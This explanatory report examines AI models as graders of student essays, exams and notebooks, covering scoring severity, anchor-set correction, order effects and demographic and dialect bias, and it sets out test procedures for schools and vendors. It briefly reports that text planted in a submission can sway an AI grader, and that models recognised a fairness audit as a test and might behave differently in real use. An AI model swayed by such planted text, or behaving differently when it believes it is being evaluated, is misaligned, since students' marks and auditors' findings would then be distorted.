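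The test conditions also differed from those in a classroom. Sunkavalli limited replies to 100 tokens, so the models could not reason through the rubric before giving a score, as many chatbots now do. The newest models in the audit were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. Rewording the rubric barely changed the models' order from lenient to severe on the Portuguese essays, but changed it considerably on the English ones. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence of how a different model would score with a different rubric. The wide variation in severity is better supported, since it appeared in both languages.

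### The audit's pass mark applied to 30 essays

Sunkavalli also calculated how severe scoring affects pass and fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper models.

Sunkavalli corrected the model's scores using an anchor set, a fixed set of pieces already scored by humans. The method subtracts the model's average on the anchors from the human average and adds the difference to every new score. With 100 anchor essays, the share wrongly failed dropped to 10%, but the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, because raising every score by the same amount also moved some weak essays above the passing mark.

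| | Share of all essays | Out of 30 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly failed before correction | 56% | About 17 |
| Wrongly passed before correction | 1% | 0 |
| Wrongly failed after correction | 10% | About 3 |
| Wrongly passed after correction | 16% | About 5 |

Correction reduces the number of wrong results from about 17 to about 8, which is still far too many for a decision that matters. The numbers would be different for an ordinary class, because Sunkavalli selected essays from across the range of human scores rather than taking them as they came, and the example uses an especially severe model. There would be fewer errors in a class where most students pass comfortably, and perhaps more in one where many scores are close to the pass mark. Some of the 8 may also be mistakes in the human scores.

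The English essays provide a sounder check, because one trained rater's scores can serve as the reference and the other's can be compared with the models' scores. On one set, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the uncorrected models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%. The second human rater wrongly failed 4%.

A small anchor set provides most of the reduction in error that a large one does. Averaged over all the models, the typical error on the Portuguese essays was 191 points before correction, 167 with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The error then stops falling because the rest comes from disagreement about individual essays, like model B's in the invented example.

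### Better results on a handwritten exam

More favourable evidence comes from a computer graphics course at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a real 20-mark midterm exam that students had answered by hand in a mixture of Arabic and English. The model ran inside Claude Code, which lets it open files and carry out a long task by itself. It read a marking scheme, a set of grading rules and an output format, then marked 60 papers in about 45 minutes.

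AlGhamdi had already marked a sample of the papers without seeing the AI's marks. On 20 of them, the two sets of totals had a correlation of .97 and differed by 0.85 marks on average. The AI's totals were slightly higher, by 0.68 marks. Claude marked another 15 papers twice, a week apart. The intraclass correlation was .96, and the two totals differed by 0.78 marks on average and by 2 marks at most.

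Agreement between Claude and AlGhamdi depended on the type of question. They gave the same mark to 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers but only 11 of 20 drawings. When Claude marked 15 drawings again, it gave the same mark to only 5. Its explanations of what was wrong with a drawing were fully accurate in 3 of 11 cases, compared with more than 90% for every other type of question. Claude also tended to reward keywords. In a question about a friend's misleading advice on screen refresh rates, it gave marks for correct definitions that did not address the advice.

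The headline figures are somewhat too favorable to the AI. After comparing the marks, AlGhamdi re-examined many of the disagreements and changed 18 marks for individual answers before calculating agreement on the 20 papers. Eight of the changes raised a human mark to match the AI's, and seven overrode the AI's mark. On the 15 papers without such changes, Claude's first set of totals was off by an average of 1.45 marks and too high by an average of 1.18, although the correlation was still .95. AlGhamdi taught the course, wrote the exam and was the only human grader, so the study shows how closely Claude can follow one teacher's marking scheme. Another expert might have marked the papers differently.

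Even AlGhamdi's less favorable figures are much better than Sunkavalli's, and the task probably explains much of the difference. AlGhamdi's exam had 20 small items, five of them multiple choice, and errors on separate items partly cancel in the total. Each item had a specified answer, whereas an essay on *Macbeth* has no answer key. AlGhamdi's Claude could also work through each paper at length, while Sunkavalli's models had to answer almost immediately. Daniel's teacher can reasonably hope for results like AlGhamdi's on a quiz or short-answer test, but those results are weak evidence of how well AI would score essays.

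### Marking the same work again

Machine learning students often submit notebooks, which combine code, charts and written analysis. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had several OpenAI models grade the same homework from 23 students five times. With GPT-4.1, 65% of the students got the same total every time, and nobody's total varied by more than 1 point. GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, was less consistent. Only 13% of the students got the same total every time, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to temperature, a setting that controls randomness, which they could set to zero for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5.

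The same system agreed fairly well with human graders. When it regraded 171 old lab tests with GPT-4.1, correlations with the staff's marks ranged from .73 to .98 across nine tests, and the average error ranged from about 4% to 20% of the available marks. Two instructors also independently graded five students' homework. Their kappa with each other was .77, lower than the system's kappa with either of them. But five students are too few to show that the system is better, and the instructors had helped to build it. In a separate test, the researchers found that text planted in a submission can sway an AI grader.

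An essay's mark can also depend on which essays came before it in the chat. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 reports from a graduate software engineering course. Grok 4.1 Fast graded each report in a fresh session. It then graded them all in one continuing conversation, either in alphabetical order of file name or in reverse. The researchers repeated each arrangement three times.

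Grades in the continuing conversations differed significantly from those in fresh sessions. Reversing the order did not significantly change the overall level of the grades, but it did change how the reports ranked. The intraclass correlation between the two orders was only .53, and the correlation between alphabetical order and fresh sessions was .37. Weak work was identified best in fresh sessions, where 42% of the reports that teaching assistants had graded B or lower fell in the bottom fifth, compared with 33% in alphabetical order and 25% in reverse. This advantage is tentative because the percentages are based on about a dozen reports, but the change in the grades themselves is better established.

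Many teachers probably mark a whole class in one long chat, as the SchoolAI logs suggest. If Daniel's teacher pastes in his essay after a brilliant one, the chatbot may give it a different mark than if she had started with his, even though the essay is the same.

Late-2026 models still often give slightly different scores when they mark the same work more than once. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on marking AI-written projects with a detailed rubric. When a model marked the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average, and all three were identical for only 12% of projects. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 were among the most consistent, with differences of about 2 points. Alexander could not afford to test the most expensive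 models, such as Anthropic's Fable.

The choice of model affected marks much more than chance did. The average mark given to the same projects ranged from 55% by Opus 5.5 to 78% by Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Except for Haiku, which was erratic, the models ranked the projects similarly, with correlations between .78 and .99.

The models sometimes gave high marks to incorrect work. Alexander planted seven errors, one at a time, in a good project that the models had scored at 95% on average. Invented data lowered the average to 14%, but a false main result in the headline lowered it by only 3 points, and Opus 5.5 deducted nothing for it. A model can apply a rubric's items on structure and presentation quite consistently while missing a mistake that makes the conclusion false.

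Asking a second chatbot to check the first one's marks gives less reassurance than asking a colleague. In a University of Cambridge test on 761 undergraduate psychology essays, different AI models' marks were much closer to one another than to human examiners' marks. Two models could agree on a low mark because both undervalue an original argument, so their agreement wouldn't show that the argument is weak.

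### Why some studies find AI too harsh and others too generous

AlGhamdi found Claude slightly generous, but Alexander found that all seven models gave real students' work lower marks on average than teaching assistants had. Across 56 undergraduate data science projects, the gap ranged from 6 points out of 100 for Haiku 4.5 to 48 for GPT-6 Sol. Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, at .74, but were 41 points lower on average. A teacher who chose it for its correlation would have failed many sound projects.

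This is partly because many models avoid extreme marks. Suppose a model moves every mark halfway towards 12, so that an essay worth 18 gets 15 and an essay worth 6 gets 9. It would lower a strong class's average from 15 to 13.5 and raise a weak class's average from 9 to 10.5, so the first class's teacher would call the model harsh and the second's would call it generous.

In the Cambridge study, the models routinely undervalued essays that examiners had given top marks and overvalued essays that examiners had ranked among the lowest, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI grading risks 'homogenised' university marking, Cambridge study warns*. ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment* reports that the AI's marks fell in the same degree band as the examiners' between 35% and 63% of the time, depending on the university.

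Sunkavalli's models also avoided extreme scores on the Portuguese essays, scoring 62 points above the human reference on the weakest fifth and 216 below it on the strongest. But some of this pattern would appear even with perfect AI graders. The essays with the lowest human scores include some that a person marked too low, and a second grader will usually score those higher. On the English essays, Sunkavalli could use the second rater to remove this effect. The models still avoided extremes on two of the four essay sets, but not on a third, and on the fourth they did the reverse.

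Scores also depend on the rubric. AlGhamdi's review of earlier research describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 scored medical students' short answers too generously when it had no rubric for the question. With a rubric, its scores no longer differed significantly from those of human graders. A rubric does not always prevent generous scoring, though. In AlGhamdi's own study, Claude had a detailed rubric and still scored generously, perhaps because it gave credit for keywords. Alexander's rubric was strict, with 10 of its 108 points reserved for an in-depth appendix on surveys, sampling or observational data. The models may have applied it literally, while the teaching assistants made allowances for the undergraduates because they were beginners.

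Calling an AI mark "too harsh" assumes that the human marks are right. A teaching assistant who wants to encourage students, an exam board's trained rater and a website that corrects practice essays will set different standards, so the same AI mark could be harsh by one standard and generous by another.

How harshly an AI model scores depends on the model, its version, the rubric, the students and the human scores used for comparison, so a teacher cannot rely on a published study to correct for it. She has to measure it with her own assignment and rubric. On the Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some models much harsher and others more lenient.

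### A procedure for checking and correcting an AI grader

The following procedure combines ordinary statistics with remedies that researchers have tested. Daniel's teacher could use it for essays that her department sets every year.

1. **Write the rubric.** It should describe what earns marks at each level and include sample essays from weak to strong. The teacher uses the same wording every time, since a paraphrase can change the scores. If she wants to report separate marks for argument, evidence and style, she should ask for each in a separate request.

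2. **Build an anchor set.** She collects 30 essays from earlier years, removes the names and includes strong, weak and borderline work. Two teachers mark them independently, before anyone sees the AI's marks, and settle their differences. Her school must have authorized this use of student work, as with any other essay she gives the tool.

3. **Calculate and test the correction.** The AI marks 20 of the anchors. If the teachers' average is 12.5 and the AI's is 11, she adds 1.5 to each new mark, and Daniel's 13 becomes 14.5. She then tries the correction on the other ten anchors to see how large the remaining errors are.

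4. **Start a fresh session for every essay.** Each new chat contains the rubric, the sample essays and one student's work. She also turns off any feature that carries information over from earlier chats.

5. **Keep the version fixed.** She notes the model's exact name and version and uses it for the whole class set. Many chatbots and school products don't let a teacher choose the version, which makes the last step more important.

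6. **Re-check the anchors.** Before each round of marking, the AI scores the same 20 anchors again, and she compares the new marks with the old. If the average has moved noticeably, she calculates a new correction before marking anyone's work.

The correction in step 3 is uncertain by about 2/√20, or 0.45 of a mark, if the gap between the teachers' mark and the AI's typically varies by 2 marks from essay to essay. That is acceptable, but Daniel's corrected mark could still easily be 2 marks out, because the correction removes only the average difference in severity, not the disagreement about individual essays. A corrected mark of 9 or 11 is therefore too uncertain to show whether a student has passed, and the teacher should read such essays herself.

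She should also look at weak and strong anchors separately. If the AI gives weak essays 1 mark too many and strong essays 3 too few, adding the same number to every mark will inflate the weak essays' marks further. A straight-line correction, which raises high marks more than low ones, would work better. In Sunkavalli's data it reduced the typical error to 154 points, compared with 160 for adding the same number to every mark, but that difference is too small to be sure of. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178, because it fitted chance patterns in the anchor set. A correction that works on average can still be wrong for particular groups of students, which needs a separate test.

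The re-check in step 6 can detect large changes but not small ones. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 anchors were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change between Opus versions needed about 100. If a teacher's 20 anchors typically move by 1.5 marks between checks, the uncertainty in the average change is 1.5/√20, or about 0.34, so an average change of more than about 0.7 is unlikely to be due to chance.

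Computing costs matter much less to the decision than teachers' time. Hajizada and colleagues paid about $2.41 to grade 23 students' homework once with GPT-4.1, and estimated that grading it by hand would have taken about 10 hours. But marking 30 anchors takes as long as marking a class of 30, so the procedure saves no time on an assignment that one teacher sets once. It starts to save time when several teachers share the anchors or use them for several years. For a one-off essay, Daniel's teacher would do better to mark the class herself, then ask the AI for its own marks and reread any essay where the two marks differ widely.

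## Testing whether scores treat groups of students differently

An anchor set corrects a model's average severity, so every essay gets the same adjustment. Suppose the model is 1 mark too harsh on three quarters of a class and 3 marks too harsh on the other quarter, who are still learning English. The correction adds the average of 1.5 marks to every score. The English learners are then still 1.5 marks short, and everyone else gets half a mark too many. Researchers look for such gaps with two kinds of test, which can give opposite results for the same model.

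### What each test measures

In a label-swap test, the AI scores the same work twice, and only the description of the student changes. The result is the average difference over n pieces of work:

effect = (1/n) Σ (score of piece i with label B − score of piece i with label A)

Both versions contain the same work, so the test needs no human scores, and writing quality cannot explain a gap in marks. If the average difference in marks is clearly not zero, the label affected the marks. However, the test covers only the labels the researchers chose. It cannot show whether dialect or sentence structure affects the marks, because these are the same in both versions. A name is also an imprecise label, since it can suggest ethnicity, sex, age and social class at once.

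A group comparison uses work by real students that humans have already scored, and the AI usually gets no information about the writers:

gap = average of (AI score − human score) in group A − the same average in group B

This test picks up any difference in treatment that comes from the writing itself, but it does not show the cause, and any bias in the human scores carries over into the result. Suppose two groups write equally well and deserve an average of 13, but human graders give group A 12 and group B 13. A model that copies the graders has a gap of zero and seems fair, while a model that gives both groups 13 has a gap of 1 mark and seems to favour group A.

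### The ETS study of GPT-4o

In the best-known group comparison, from 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, a large American testing organization, had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. According to The Hechinger Report, the model used the same six-point scoring guide as the expert raters and had no information about the students' ethnicity. Its scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the raters.

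| | Human average | GPT-4o average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American students | 4.3 | 3.2 | −1.1 |
| White, Black and Hispanic students | Varied by group | Varied by group | About −0.9 |

The gap is −1.1 − (−0.9), or −0.2, equivalent to 0.8 of a mark on a 20-mark scale. Johnson and Zhang did not know what caused it.

A model that avoids top scores could produce this gap without reacting to ethnicity. Suppose it takes an average of 0.8 points off essays that humans scored below 5, and 1.6 points off essays that humans scored 5 or 6 (the figures are invented). A group with 10% of its essays in the top range would lose an average of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.6, or 0.88 points, and a group with 40% in that range would lose 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.6, or 1.12 points. These results almost match those of ETS.

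The real scores make this explanation plausible. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three, and Asian American students were the strongest writers in the collection. Researchers could check by comparing students from different groups whose essays got the same human score. If the gap disappeared, the model's tendency to give few high scores would explain it. Strong writers would still lose marks they had earned, but giving the model sample essays that deserve a 6 might help. Samples probably wouldn't help if the model were reacting to how a particular group writes.

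A later analysis, *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025), found no such penalty. The researchers had GPT-4o score about 5,200 essays for the Learning Agency, an education research firm. Their prompt included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received that score, whereas ETS had given no samples. The differences between AI and human averages were small in every group, and for Asian and Pacific Islander students the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o gave no 6s, but few students could lose a 6 because humans had given one to only about 0.6% of these essays, compared with 5.6% in the ETS collection.

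Burleigh and colleagues also reported that the AI scored Black students well below Asian and Pacific Islander students, with a Cohen's d of 0.71. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and 0.5 is conventionally considered medium. Human raters' scores differed in the same direction, so this gap in the AI's scores does not show that the AI added bias, although the AI and the raters could share a bias.

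Older scoring programs sometimes erred in the other direction. The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study in which ETS's e-rater inflated the English-test scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. A 2021 system built on BERT, an earlier language model, also gave Asian Americans higher scores than human raters did.

### Names and descriptions attached to the work

Early label-swap tests found mostly small effects with no consistent direction. Burleigh and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT scored students described as Black or white higher than students described as Hispanic or without a race. In a demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave the same third-grade essay a higher score with the label "White" than with the label "Black", but one essay is very little evidence. A 2024 test on Punya Mishra's blog changed a detail in a passage so that the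 student mentioned either rap or classical music. Only one of five models, GPT-4 Turbo, gave significantly different scores (77.2 out of 100 for rap and 79.0 for classical). A Claude model gave the two versions nearly equal scores but wrote its comments at a lower reading level for the rap version.

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that demographic details can raise scores. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored personal writing by 652 adolescents with and without a description of the writer, and adding the description raised scores by an average of 2.2 points out of 100. The paper interprets this as possible "fairness inflation", meaning that models may now overscore marginalized students to seem fair.

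The results by group do not fit that interpretation well. Scores rose by 2.2 points for transgender and gender-diverse students and 1.8 for Hispanic students, but also by 1.7 for white students, and they did not change significantly for Black or Asian students. Many of the white students may have belonged to another marginalized group, since 79% of the sample was LGBQ+. Any personal description may also raise the scores a model gives. A rubric did not solve the problem. The rubric alone lowered scores by 3 points, but adding the description brought them back to about what they were without either.

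Few tests have been run on current models. The closest is *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) by Popov, an economist at Cardiff University. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing quality of four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10. For each text, only the filename in the prompt changed, attributing the text to Sergey, to Chen, to one of three AI models or to nobody. Each model scored every combination of text and filename 152 times. The table shows how much higher or lower the texts scored under "Chen" than under "Sergey".

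| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching-certificate assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Article on junior chess | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Sample exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The average effects are close to zero, but the effects on single texts are larger. Gemini's largest effect, −0.35 for the name Chen, would take 0.7 of a mark off a score out of 20, yet the same name raised the score of another text. A student called Chen might therefore get a higher mark on one assignment and a lower mark on another because of their name.

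The averages are also less certain than 152 repetitions suggest, because repetition shows precisely how a model treats these four texts but gives little evidence about others. If the four are treated as a sample of all the texts a teacher might submit, Gemini's average of −0.05 has a margin of error of about ±0.4. Popov also tested only one name per group, used no rubric, and asked for a bare number without reasoning.

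Labeling a text as AI-written lowered scores more consistently than any other label, including those for ethnicity. In a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts, all three models scored a text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower on average when the filename credited an AI model than when it credited a person. If a teacher mentions to a grading tool that she suspects a student of using ChatGPT, the tool may therefore give a slightly lower mark.

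Outside education, a larger audit found no reliable effect of names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They planted artificial disparities and detected them, so their method could have found a real effect of sufficient size. However, the models nearly always recognized an undisguised audit as a test, and might behave differently in ordinary use. The models also favoured whichever candidate was listed first, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the audit. A teacher who asks a chatbot to compare several essays in one prompt could get results skewed by their order in the same way.

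### Differences in the writing itself

Removing the name from an essay does not hide how the student writes. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 correct answers in standard English, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 graded all the answers out of 10. The altered essays received lower marks, even though the models had explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

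| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming, only one of twelve comparisons was significant. Qwen scored maths answers 0.40 lower when they had non-native phrasing. One likely reason for the lack of other significant differences is that a maths answer can be checked however the student words it, while the quality of an argument is hard to separate from its wording. Rewriting an essay in slang may also make the argument less precise, so some of the deductions could be fair. The researchers wrote all the answers themselves, and both models are now old.

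The result matters for Daniel, whose IEP may entitle him to marking that ignores spelling. His teacher can tell the chatbot not to deduct marks for spelling, but the essays with grammar and spelling errors lost the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.2 marks out of 20 despite an instruction like that. She would do better to give the chatbot a copy of his essay with the spelling corrected.

Real maths answers in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, gave a similar result to the invented ones. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, collected 394 such answers by middle and high school students. They standardized one feature in each, for example changing "you is adding 200" to "you are adding 200". GPT-4o's scores for the two versions differed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not significant.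 Other dialect features often remained in both versions, so the test could have missed an effect of the dialect as a whole.

The same researchers tried a prompt that described the dialect and told GPT-4o not to penalize it. Scores rose by 0.34 for the original answers, but also by 0.26 for the partly standardized ones. The new prompt also had an easier rubric, which no longer required a complete explanation for full marks, so the rise is weak evidence that the instruction about dialect worked.

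Hints about family wealth changed the maths scores that some models gave. In *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, eight models graded two versions of a student's work 30 times each. One version mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other mentioned Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the Dollar General version about 10 points out of 100 lower, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it about 2 points lower. GPT-4o mini scored it 1 point higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

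The other five models showed no gap, but only because they gave both versions full marks, although a third of the answers were wrong. Their scores therefore can't show whether they would mark down one student's mistakes more than another's. The two versions also differed in more than wealth, since a quinceañera is a Latin American celebration. In the example printed in the paper, the cheaper shop's version ends in $23.0 instead of $23.03, and the models may have deducted marks for that slip.

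A student's first language can also affect essay scores. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained for essay scoring to mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. ETS raters had already sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within each band, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than speakers of Japanese, Korean or Chinese, on a scale that ran to 5. Among essays the raters had placed in the low band, the model put 52% of the European-language group's in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian-language group's.

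Gayed ruled out one explanation, since essays from the language groups most common in the scoring examples used for training did not score higher. The model may instead react to typical phrasing or errors, or the European group's essays may have been better within each band, since each of the three bands covers a wide range of quality. Not all systems show such a gap. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no language, gender or task bias in scores for French certification essays, at least among the essays used for that analysis.

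A model can sometimes infer a writer's background from the text. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether each of about 5,600 US school essays was written by a native English speaker. It answered almost every time and was right in 82% of cases, but always answering "native" would have done better because about 90% of the students were native speakers. When asked about gender, GPT-4o gave a definite answer for only 8% of essays, but 92% of those answers were right.

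GPT-4o scored the same essays in separate sessions. Among students whose language background it had identified correctly, its typical scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers, on a six-point scale. The difference almost disappeared among students whose background it had misidentified. This does not prove that the model uses its guess when it scores, because an essay with many signs of a second language is easier to identify and may also be harder to score.

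### Which findings hold up

| Source | Design | Work | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hechinger Report | Group comparison | School essays | GPT-4o | Asian Americans 0.2 lower on a 6-point scale |
| Burleigh and colleagues | Group comparison | School essays | GPT-4o | No meaningful gap |
| Gayed | Group comparison | English-test essays | Trained Gemma 3 | East Asian group 0.2 to 0.3 lower on a 5-point scale |
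| *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* | Label added | Personal writing | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 | Most groups about 2 higher out of 100 |
| Popov | Label swap | Mixed prose | Three models from 2026 | Average near zero, larger effects on single texts |
| Jadhav and colleagues | Altered style | Essays | Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 | 0.3 to 1.9 lower out of 10 |
| Jadhav and colleagues | Altered style | Maths, programming | Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 | Little effect |
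| Siedahmed and colleagues | Altered dialect | Maths answers | GPT-4o | No significant difference |
| *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* | Altered family details | Maths answers | Eight older models | Poorer student lower with two models |

In these studies, whether an AI grader favours or penalizes an ethnic group varies with the model, the prompt and the kind of work, so a teacher cannot infer from the ETS result that her own chatbot marks Asian American students too low.

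Names and descriptions attached to a student's work usually have small average effects on scores, and teachers can avoid them by leaving this information out. Writing style had the largest effects in the table, and a teacher cannot remove it without rewriting the essay. Style had much less influence on maths and programming scores, so the risk seems greatest for essays.

The main uncertainty is whether current models still react to writing style. Popov used the newest models in the table but did not vary the style. Newer models may follow an instruction to ignore informal language more reliably, but that needs testing.

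### How human graders compare

Teachers' marks can also depend on who they think wrote the work. In a 2020 experiment, David Quinn of the University of Southern California showed 1,549 US teachers a short piece by a second-grade boy about his weekend. Half saw a version that named the boy's brother Dashawn, which suggests a Black family, and half saw one that named him Connor, which suggests a white family. Quinn reports in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* that about 35% of teachers rated the Connor version at grade level or above, compared with 30% for the Dashawn version (the exact difference was 4.7 percentage points).

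The same teachers then used a rubric that covered only how well the writer recounted an event. The difference disappeared, with about 37% rating each version as recounting the event with some detail or better. However, the rubric always came second and had four levels, while the grade-level scale had seven, so Quinn could not be sure that the clearer criteria were the cause. The teachers also did not know the boy, and a rubric may do less to counter an opinion formed over a whole year.

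Another study, *Discrimination in Grading?* (Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme, 2026), compared German teachers' ratings with anonymously graded tests. Minority students scored lower on the tests, but the gap was significantly smaller in the teachers' ratings. The teachers may have been lenient, or they may have seen abilities that the tests missed.

Human graders also react to dialect. According to Siedahmed and colleagues, earlier research found that people penalized African American English more heavily than poor writing, and that GPT-4 was slightly less biased than people were. This affects how to interpret comparisons between groups, because graders can see a student's dialect even when names are hidden.

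A clear rubric is worth using whether a teacher or an AI is grading, but hiding the student's identity is more dependable. The identity is easy to hide from an AI, but a teacher often recognizes the handwriting or remembers the draft.

### A test for a school or vendor

A label-swap test is most useful for products that automatically send the student's name or profile to the model, but a group comparison is needed even when the model never receives a name. Both require enough student work to tell a real gap from chance, which a study by the tutoring nonprofit UPchieve lacked. *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* compared AI ratings of 66 tutoring sessions with students' test scores and found no significant racial differences. But its margins of error were so wide that even an average 15% lower for one group could have been due to chance.

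The usual formula for the number of essays in a label-swap test, a version of which Popov used, is

n = σ²(1.96 + 1.28)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, and σ is how much the difference between the two scores typically varies from essay to essay. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ. If σ is 1.5 marks out of 20 and Δ is half a mark, the test needs about 95 essays. A group comparison needs twice as many essays per group for the same σ, because it compares different students. If σ for the gap between AI and human marks is 2 marks, detecting the same half-mark effect takes about 340 essays per group.

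A vendor could use about 100 essays for the label swap and about 350 per group for the group comparison. The values of σ are guesses, so the vendor should first measure them in a small pilot. Scoring the same essay many times does not replace using more essays. The number needed also depends on what the rubric rewards. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that very small samples are often enough to detect a model's bias in scoring basic features of writing, but that detecting bias in scoring higher-order qualities usually takes much larger samples.

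For the label swap, the vendor should use several names per group and put them where the product normally would. It should also swap two names from the same group, to see how much a change that ought not to matter affects the score. Everything else has to stay the same:

- the model version and its settings
- the rubric and the rest of the prompt
- a fresh session for every essay
- the way the essay reaches the model, since Popov got different marks for an uploaded file and for pasted text

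Two trained people should independently score every essay without seeing students' names. The vendor can sort the essays by the first person's scores, then compare the AI's scores with the second person's for each group at each score level. Comparing within levels distinguishes a general tendency to give few top marks from a difference in how the AI scores groups. The second person's scores are needed because, among essays the first person scored the same, those from a group with lower average scores are more likely to have been scored too high by chance, which could make an accurate AI appear biased against that group. The vendor can keep the demographic data in a spreadsheet that the model never receives.

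A third check tests whether writing style affects scores. Someone fluent in the dialect or familiar with typical learner errors rewrites about 100 essays without changing the argument, and a teacher confirms that both versions deserve the same mark under the rubric. The analysis is the same as for a label swap.

There is no agreed size of gap at which a school should stop using an AI grader. Burleigh and colleagues counted a difference as meaningful from a Cohen's d of 0.5. If marks typically vary by 3 out of 20, that is 1.5 marks, nearly twice the ETS gap and too much for a systematic error that may recur on every assignment. Half a mark is a more defensible limit. With the sample sizes above, each result has a margin of error of about 0.3, which suggests three outcomes:

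| Average gap, in marks out of 20 | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Continue, since a true gap above 0.5 is unlikely |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Score more essays, and do not let the AI's marks count until the result is clear |
| Above 0.5 | Stop using the scores for this kind of work until the vendor has fixed the cause and repeated the test |

The vendor should also compare how often the AI fails work from each group that both human scorers passed, because a small average gap in scores can still make a large difference to students near the pass mark.

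A passing result applies only to the model version, rubric and kind of work that the vendor tested. Few schools have 350 essays from each group, let alone two people free to score them all, so this test is mostly a job for vendors and large districts. A single school can run the label swap and the style check, and ask for the vendor's group results before it buys the product.

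## Writing feedback, behaviour plans and reports

A vendor can compare two scores by subtraction, but comments are harder to compare because two comments on the same essay can differ in tone, subject and how demanding they are. Daniel's teacher told the chatbot that he was lazy and had an IEP for dyslexia, and it gave her a comment along with the score of 13. Researchers have tested how very similar descriptions affect written feedback.

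### What one added sentence changes

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used 600 persuasive eighth-grade essays from a public collection. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-shaped hill on Mars is a natural landform. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two of Meta's Llama models) commented on passages from each essay in the role of a middle school English teacher.

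Every model commented on every essay 13 times. The first prompt contained nothing about the writer. Each of the other 12 added one sentence, such as "The student is White" or "The student has a learning disability designation". This made the study a label-swap test of comments instead of scores.

The researchers then looked for words that a description made more or less common. Suppose a word makes up a share p of the comments written with one description, and a share q of the comments used for comparison. They calculated

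log[p / (1 − p)] − log[q / (1 − q)]

and divided the result by its standard error to get a z-score, after steadying the estimates for rare words. A word counted as distinctive if its z-score was beyond ±1.96, if it appeared at least 30 times and if more than one model showed the difference. The 20 words that rose most clearly became the vocabulary for that description.

The baseline was comments for white students when comparing by race, male students when comparing by gender, and motivated students when comparing by motivation. For English learners and students with a learning disability, it was comments written without any description. The last column below gives the share of words that came from each vocabulary, first without a description and then with it, excluding common words like "the" and words about the essay topic.

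| Description | More common | Less common | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% to 8.7% |
| Learning disability | let's, try, shorter, simpler | analysis, reasoning, compelling | 3.3% to 6.6% |
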